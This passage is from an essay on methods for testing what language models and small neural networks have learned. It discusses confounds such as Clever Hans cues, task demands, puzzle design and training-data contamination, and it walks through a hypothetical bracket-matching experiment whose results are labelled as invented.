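*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison of this kind for Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 further trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur's developers presented it as a candidate for a unified model of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models only a description of one of the tasks, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A good fit on that task therefore doesn't require Centaur's extra training, and the fit is weak evidence that Centaur makes choices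 the way people do.

### Several learners, several training runs

Networks of the same design can differ widely when trained from different starting weights, as McCoy and colleagues found with English questions, so each new run is like testing another person. Even five successes in five runs are compatible with a design that succeeds only about 55% of the time, since such a design would pass all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). As with the finches, the results should include each run's score as well as the average.

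Asking one network the same question repeatedly only measures how much that network's answers vary. People outside a company can't retrain its commercial models, so they usually have to compare models from different developers. These models differ in much more than their starting weights, so agreement among them is encouraging, but disagreement is hard to interpret.

### Clever Hans

An experimenter can also give away the answer. Clever Hans, a German horse, answered arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof, and a 1904 investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. Mitchell (2025), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found in 1907 that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for slight changes in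 expression that showed when to stop tapping. Pfungst gave these signs himself even when he tried to suppress them.

Hans still succeeded when earlier investigators sent his trainer away, because any questioner who knew the answer could provide the cue. In a modern experiment, a computer can present the items, and anyone who scores responses by hand should not know which kind of item the learner received. The same precaution applies to conversations with a language model, because an experimenter who asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers reveals when the model should change its answer.

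The materials can also contain a cue. In a 2007 study by Hamlin and colleagues, infants reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet climb a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. The team concluded that infants prefer helpful behavior. Five years later, Scarf's team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, infants preferred the pusher. Hamlin replied that the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell considers such prolonged disputes essential to progress and unfortunately rare in AI research.

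### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists call what a learner knows its competence, and what it does on a particular task its performance. People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", for example, but linguists have long attributed this to limited working memory rather than ignorance of the grammar. Animals may also fail a test because they lack motivation or fear a new object.

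Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give an example from research on dogs. Experimenters hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there, and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, which suggested that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Researchers later found that the moving container had distracted the dogs, and that dogs succeeded on other tests of the same ability.

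In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for similar effects in language models. A task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the ability the experimenter wants to measure. To test grammar, they either asked a model which of two sentences was more grammatical or compared the probabilities it gave them. Asking requires the model to understand the question as well as the grammar. Models did worse when asked, and the difference was largest for models that were small or had little training.

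Hu and Frank found a similar gap between writing an answer and choosing one from a list. Guessing could explain part of that gap, because a model with no relevant ability will sometimes choose the right answer by chance but will almost never write it by chance. The grammar comparison avoids this problem, since guessing gives 50% accuracy with either method.

Someone could blame task demands for any failure, so this explanation needs its own test. The experimenter has to name the demand, remove it without changing the structure, and see whether the score rises. Learners that never trained on the structure should take the easier version too. If their scores rise just as much, the change may only have made the answers easier to guess.

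### The Tower of Hanoi

A dispute over puzzles shows how much a task's design can affect conclusions about a language model. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee's team at Apple found that the accuracy of models that write out their reasoning fell to zero once puzzles became complex enough. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

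In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee's team had counted these cases as failures. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested only solvable versions in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

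The Tower of Hanoi results are harder to interpret. Lawsen argued that models could solve the puzzle but stopped before writing out every move, sometimes with a remark about keeping the answer short. In a test with few trials, Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and several models usually wrote a correct one. But programs for this puzzle are common, so a model could write one from memory without being able to carry out the steps.

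Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, and they concluded that the puzzle itself was too hard for the model. However, their method still required a long run of correct moves. A solver that knows the procedure and gets each move right 99% of the time will complete the 255 moves for eight disks only about 8% of the time.

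Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a more detailed account of such failures, in which small errors inside the network accumulate until they cross a threshold. Their formula depends on the task's length c, a noise rate r, and the number of directions q in which errors can occur. For q = 2 it becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The procedure is the same at every length, even though the drop looks like a sudden collapse. The formula fit most of the results from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely in one case. A good fit shows that a steep fall in accuracy is poor evidence against the models having used the right procedure, though it doesn't prove that they used it.

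### Nested sentences and plausible meanings

Accuracy can fall with depth for the same reason, so a declining score is not enough to test nesting. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) compares sentences with plausible and implausible meanings. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", general knowledge helps identify who chased whom. In "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", it suggests the wrong answer. A model that relies only on grammar should do equally well on both kinds.

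Without written reasoning, versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek answered about 80% of questions correctly with one nested clause and between 24% and 52% with six. Average scores for plausible and implausible sentences were similar up to two nested clauses, began to differ at three, and were more than 9 percentage points apart at six. Memory errors alone would explain the general decline but not this growing difference, which suggests that the models relied more on meaning as the grammar became harder to follow.

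However, the two sets also differed in vocabulary. The implausible sentences used odd verbs such as "neighed at" and "echolocated", which may explain some of the difference. Using the same nouns and verbs in both sets, but in different combinations, would separate the two explanations.

Madhusudan and colleagues found that models did better when they could write out their reasoning, which gives them more time and memory. At least some of their failures when they couldn't do so therefore reflected the conditions of the test. This finding counts against *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), which argues that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to current language models because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how they handle nested sentences.

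### Transitive inference in GPT-4o

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply methods from animal research to a language model. They recommend five principles:

- Design controls as an opponent would. Chimpanzees in one study chose matching pictures more than 90% of the time, but controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules rather than a general idea of matching.
- Vary the materials. Brannon and Terrace used seven sets of pictures to check that monkeys were responding to the number of objects and not to their size or area.
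- Study the kinds of failure as well as the success rate.
- Keep claims about behavior separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
- Suit the task to the learner, while noting the learner's general limitations.

The example is transitive inference, concluding that A > C from A > B and B > C. In the first experiment, GPT-4o received a list of comparisons between neighboring items and answered questions about all possible pairs. The items were animals in order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random strings, and the comparisons used either "bigger than" or the symbol >.

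The second experiment used no such words. In each trial, GPT-4o chose between two unrelated words and was told whether its choice was correct. Seven words formed a hidden order from A to G, and training presented each of the six neighboring pairs ten times. The test then paired words that had not appeared together, such as B and F. It left out A and G because A was always correct in training and G never was, so a model could judge those words without any inference.

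| Items | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single letters, simple questions | 100 |
| Animals in order of size | 97 |
| Random strings | 92 |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78 |
| Words learned by trial and error | 40 |

Guessing would give 50%. The random strings serve as a baseline because GPT-4o had not already learned an order for them. Animals in the correct order raised accuracy by 5 points and animals in the wrong order lowered it by 14, so what the model had learned about real animals interfered with its use of the list. A score from any single row would not have shown this.

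In the first experiment, accuracy also rose with the distance between two items in the order, as it does in people and several animal species. This is evidence that the learner places the items along a line, which should make distant pairs easier to compare. Working through a chain of comparisons should make them harder, because they take more steps.

But a model that had learned only which items are at the ends might also show the effect. With seven items, two of the five pairs at distance 2 include an end item, while every pair at distance 5 or 6 does. Scores for the pairs without end items would help settle this. Accuracy can also hide the effect when a model gets nearly every pair right. Singh (2026) found in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* that small networks at this level of accuracy were still more confident about distant pairs.

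Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference. The 40% result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because learning that B beats C and C beats D implies that B beats D only if the words form a single ranking, which rock, paper and scissors, for example, do not. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, make a similar point about their own task, where success shows how a network tends to generalize rather than what it can do.

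Small networks were trained only on neighboring pairs of items in an order. Networks that learned one fixed order in their weights then ordered distant pairs correctly. Networks that received a new order in each prompt learned to copy the answer from a matching pair, and failed on distant pairs away from the ends of the order. Networks of this second type also succeeded when their training included distant pairs, so they were capable of learning the task.

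Geerts and colleagues also tested seven large language models. All but the smallest did better when told to imagine the items on a number line than when told to imagine them on a circle. Adding the number-line instruction to the trial-and-error task would show whether GPT-4o had failed because it didn't treat the words as a ranking. If it then succeeded, that would mean it could apply an order once told there was one, but not that it would find one unaided.

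### Where the recommendations agree

Mitchell's six principles are that researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test alternative explanations, vary the test items, investigate mechanisms, separate competence from performance, and analyze failures, including negative results. Voudouris and colleagues focus on two errors: crediting a system with an ability it lacks, and denying that it has an ability it does have.

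All three proposals recommend ruling out other explanations for a success and checking whether a failure came from the task. Their agreement isn't independent, since Mitchell cites the other two and all three draw on the same research tradition. *Position* also endorses Morgan's canon, the disputed preference for explanations that appeal to lower mental faculties. Researchers can follow the rest of the advice without accepting the canon.

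The two kinds of precaution can conflict. An easier format may reveal an ability, but it may also add a cue. A number line, for example, supplies part of the structure. One solution is to report results with and without the easier format, rather than only the version that gives the preferred answer.

### What a pass by a large model supports

A large language model's training data may include descriptions of the test. The Tower of Hanoi and classic psychology experiments appear in many books and papers, along with their solutions. Mitchell adds that a model can piece together an answer from similar questions even if the exact one isn't in its training data. A search of that data could easily miss this.

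A stronger check changes the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. Martha Lewis and Mitchell took puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and reordered the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models tested did substantially worse. A model that fails such a test may be relying on the familiar version, or it may have learned the rule but still be influenced by the usual alphabet.

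A pass achieved with written reasoning or tools is as genuine as one achieved without them, but it supports a different claim. Geerts and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no" answers so that their models couldn't work through the steps in writing. By contrast, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system, built around language models, that completed more than a million steps of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), networks trained to use an external memory or search tool could handle much larger problems than those they were trained on.

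| Condition | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Familiar items | The model can produce the answers, perhaps from memory |
| New items, answer only | The network can find the answer without writing out steps |
| New items, written reasoning | The model can find the answer when its own text serves as memory |
| The model writes a program | The model can supply a working procedure, which it may have memorized |
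| The model uses a memory or search tool | The model and the tool can solve the task together |
| A larger system checks or divides the work | The whole system can solve the task |

Results also depend on the model version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was much better at reversing a list than Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o and the other models in these studies are old by late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. Their successes may not carry over either, because further training can change how a model solves a task.

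Repeating a test on a newer model requires new items. Madhusudan and colleagues published all 9,720 of their questions, and later models may have trained on them. An experimenter could generate new sentences by the same method and give them to both the old and the new model, if the old one is still available.

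## A complete design: has a small network learned to match nested brackets?

The following small experiment is hypothetical, and its results are invented, but it uses most of the steps described so far. A researcher trains a network from scratch on strings of round and square brackets nested up to four deep, and asks whether it has learned to match them. The strings need at least two types of bracket, because with one type a network only has to count, as *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

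### The claim and its rivals

After a beginning such as ( [ ], the network gives every possible next symbol a probability. Several next symbols may be legal, but at most one of them is a closing bracket. The measure is therefore which of the two closing brackets gets the higher probability. The claim is that the network chooses the partner of the last bracket still open, as a stack would. There are four rivals:

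- Most recent: close the type opened most recently, even if that bracket is already closed.
- First opened: close the type opened first.
- Most left open: close the type with the most brackets still open.
- Untyped count: keep track of how many brackets are open but not of their types.

| Beginning | Stack | Most recent | First opened | Most left open | Untyped count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( [ ] | ) | ] | ) | ) | even split |
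| ( ( [ | ] | ] | ) | ) | even split |
| [ ( ( | ) | ) | ] | ) | even split |

No two columns are the same, so we could tell which of these rules a network consistently followed. The choice of beginnings matters. One early study asked networks only for the last closing bracket of each string, and *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019) reports the objection that this can't show a network has learned nesting with two types of bracket. For example, if one outer pair encloses the whole string, the first-opened rule always gets the last bracket right.

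None of the rivals fits all the training strings, which include ( [ ] ), but a rival can do well on average. Suppose a program writes the strings by opening or closing a bracket with equal probability whenever both are allowed, and picks each new bracket's type at random. With a limit of four levels, 5/8 of the closing brackets come straight after an opening one, and the most-recent rule gets all of these right. It also gets half of the others right by luck, for a total of 13/16, or 81%. A high average in training is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the test has to focus on beginnings where the rules give different answers.

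The most-left-open rule predicts `)` for all three beginnings, but so would a network that favored that symbol. Mirrored items with the bracket types swapped can tell the two apart: `[`, `[ [ (` and `( [ [`. The rule predicts `]` for all three of these, while a network that favors `)` will still choose `)`.

The researcher might also consider a queue, since there is evidence that people use one for nested sequences. A queue that closes the earliest bracket still open gives the same answers as the first-opened rule on all six items. The two differ on the beginning `[ (`, where the queue predicts `]` and the first-opened rule predicts `)`.

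### Balancing short patterns

The second and third beginnings in the table end in an opening bracket. In a legal string, ] never comes straight after ( and ) never comes straight after [, so a bigram model can answer both items correctly.

Better items end in a complete pair. After `( ( [ ( )`, a stack predicts `]`, while the most-recent, first-opened and most-left-open rules all predict `)`. Bigrams no longer help, because `) ]` and `) )` are about equally common in training. A 4-gram model would still succeed, since the deciding `[` is three symbols back, but each additional complete pair moves it two places farther away. With three complete pairs after the `[`, an n-gram model needs n to be at least 8.

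Each item also needs a partner that differs only in the deciding bracket. The partner of the last example is `( ( (`, where the answer is `)`. The two items have about the same chunk strength, and any n-gram model with n of 7 or less must give both the same answer, so it gets one wrong.

The partner also distinguishes the stack from a rival rule missing from the table. A network might close the type of the last symbol if that symbol is an opening bracket, and otherwise close the other type. This rule gives the same answers as the stack on all three beginnings in the table and on their mirror images, but it gives the wrong answer, ], on the partner.

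The network could also memorize whole arrangements of opening and closing brackets. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) guards against this by testing only on strings whose arrangement, ignoring bracket types, never occurred in training. With short strings, the researcher would have to deliberately leave some arrangements out of training.

### New brackets and greater depth

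For the transfer test, training also includes < > and { }, but only as complete two-symbol strings. The network can learn from these which bracket closes which, but not how the new types nest. The test then uses items such as < < { < >, where a stack predicts } as the next symbol, and its partner < < < < >, where a stack predicts >. Neither > } nor > > occurred in training, so the frequencies of adjacent pairs don't favor either answer.

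Failure on these items would be hard to interpret, because in training > always came straight after <, so the network never had to remember an open <. Comparison networks trained on all four bracket types, nested in the ordinary way, would show whether a network of this size can handle the items.

The extrapolation test uses depths 5 to 8. Training should include shallow strings at least as long as the deepest test items, with equally long gaps between partners, so that only the depth is new. Each depth needs both inner and outer items. In an inner item, the network must predict the partner of a bracket near the deepest level. In an outer item, only the outermost bracket is still open, and the network must predict its partner. For example, ( ) [ ( [ ( [ ] ) ] ) reaches depth 5 and should continue with ]. The complete pair at the start makes the first-opened rule predict ) instead.

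Without outer items, the researcher could mistake a small memory for a large one. A network that stores only the last four open brackets can answer inner items at any depth, but it has lost the bracket it needs by the end of an outer item.

### How many items and training runs

The design has 13 cells: three for the kinds of beginning in the table, one for balanced items, one for new brackets, and two for each depth from 5 to 8. Each cell contains 40 different beginnings, half of them mirror images of the other half. Repeating one beginning 40 times would add no information, because the network computes the same probabilities each time. A program can lengthen the basic beginnings with complete pairs and keep only the lengthened versions that still have the intended predictions.

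Someone guessing on 40 items gets between 14 and 26 right about 96% of the time. But across 13 cells, a guesser has about a 40% chance of falling outside that range at least once. The researcher should therefore set a stricter pass mark in advance, such as 36 of 40:

| True accuracy | Chance of at least 36 of 40 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 95% |

Forty items are therefore enough to distinguish a network that follows a rule from one that guesses, but not to distinguish 90% accuracy from 95%. A specific competing rule is even easier to detect than guessing, because a network that followed the most-recent rule would score close to zero on items like ( [ ].

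The researcher trains ten networks from different starting weights and reports each one's score, since each run counts as a separate learner.

### What published results suggest

Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, gave LSTMs the same choice between two closing brackets. Networks with 50 hidden units chose the wrong bracket only 0.38% of the time. But smaller networks trained only on odd depths made about six times as many errors on even depths, and they did worse still on depths beyond the training range. Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that the networks had not learned the rules.

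String length can be a problem as well as nesting depth. In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols. They counted a string as correct only if the network identified the legal next symbols at every step. The table shows the percentage of strings correct for two bracket types.

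| Network | Up to 50 symbols | 52 to 100 symbols | Up to 50, depth at most 10 | 52 to 100, depth at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.5 | 75.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Transformer | 95.1 | 21.8 | 99.9 | 92.1 |

When depth was limited, the LSTMs handled longer strings almost perfectly, so depth was their main difficulty. The transformers' scores also improved, but fell to 36.3% on strings of 102 to 150 symbols. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) also found that small transformers could learn two bracket types at depth 4 for every length they were trained on, but generalized poorly from 32 symbols to longer strings. This is a good reason to keep the deep test items within the training lengths.

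Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) ran the experiment closest to this design in *MapFormers*. They trained transformers on two bracket types at depth 4 and tested them up to depth 12. Ordinary transformers with two layers were almost perfect within the training range and failed beyond it. A new kind of transformer with one layer succeeded at every depth tested.

The new network keeps a running position. Each bracket type has its own direction, and an opening bracket moves the position that way while its closing partner moves it back. The position is the same after ( [ as after [ (, so the position alone doesn't show which bracket opened last. To work that out, the network has to combine it with the symbols it read at earlier positions. An item that contains both orders, such as [ ] ( [, would be a hard test of whether it does this correctly.

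Results may also differ between runs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained 270 small transformers to judge whole strings of one bracket type, using examples that fit both correct nesting and a rule that the numbers of opening and closing brackets must be equal. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where the two rules give different answers, some networks followed nesting, some followed equal numbers, and a few only checked whether the first symbol was an opening bracket. No one-layer network learned nesting, so an ordinary transformer in the bracket experiment should have at least two layers.

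The researcher should therefore expect an ordinary transformer to pass up to depth 4 and fail somewhere beyond it.

### Two invented results

The table shows how many answers out of 40 agree with the stack in two hypothetical outcomes. In both, all ten runs score within two items of these figures, and depths 6 and 7 give similar results.

| Items | Outcome 1 (invented) | Outcome 2 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
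| Like ( [ ] | 40 | 40 |
| Like ( ( [ | 40 | 40 |
| Like [ ( ( | 40 | 40 |
| Balanced, depth 4 | 40 | 39 |
| New brackets | 38 | 21 |
| Inner, depth 5 | 40 | 39 |
| Outer, depth 5 | 39 | 22 |
| Inner, depth 8 | 39 | 38 |
| Outer, depth 8 | 38 | 18 |

In outcome 1, the networks pass every cell. The balanced items rule out the four rivals, the switching rule and short n-grams, each of which would get about half of those items wrong. The new brackets rule out a procedure tied to two particular symbols, and the outer items rule out a memory for only four brackets. The researcher can conclude that networks of this design, trained this way, close the last open bracket at depths up to 8, including with types they had never seen nested. Ordinary transformers have done worse in published work, so before accepting this conclusion the researcher should check that no deep strings slipped into the training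 data.

This verdict is about the networks' choices and doesn't show that they store a stack. A transformer can look back at the whole string, so it may find the right bracket again each time. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports evidence of this in two-layer transformers. When choosing a closing bracket, the networks relied almost entirely on the position of the last open one. Blocking the link to that position lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1 point. In one training run, the network did this step in a different layer, so the researcher would have to repeat the check for each run.

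In outcome 2, the networks also match brackets correctly at depth 4, and the balanced items show that they don't rely on short patterns to do it. Beyond that depth, they answer inner items correctly and guess on outer ones, as we would expect if they remembered only the last four open brackets. If the researcher had tested only inner items, outcome 2 would have looked like successful extrapolation to depth 8.

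The score of 21 on new brackets is what guessing would produce. If the comparison networks pass those items, outcome 2's networks probably learned to store only round and square brackets. If the comparison networks fail too, the items were too hard for networks of this size, and we can infer little from the score about what the training taught.

### Why the claim stops at depth 8

Passing at depth 8 is evidence that a network can match brackets nested eight deep, but it can't show that the network would succeed at every depth. A finite automaton can handle any fixed depth with one state for each possible list of open brackets. With two bracket types, there is one empty list, two lists of one bracket, four lists of two, and so on, for a total of 2^(m+1) − 1 states at depth m. That is 31 states for depth 4 and 511 for depth 8. An automaton with 511 states would pass every item made of round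 and square brackets, and a larger one could handle the new types too.

It would be odd for a network trained only to depth 4 to learn exactly those 511 states. Outcome 1 therefore makes success at depth 9 likely, but only a test at depth 9 would confirm it, and the same question would then arise about depth 10.

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) point out in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* that a recurrent network with d units of p bits each can be in at most 2^(dp) states. To handle two bracket types at depth m, it must distinguish 2^m lists of open brackets, so it needs at least m/p units. Any such network therefore has a maximum depth it can handle, and the experiment can show only that this depth is at least 8.
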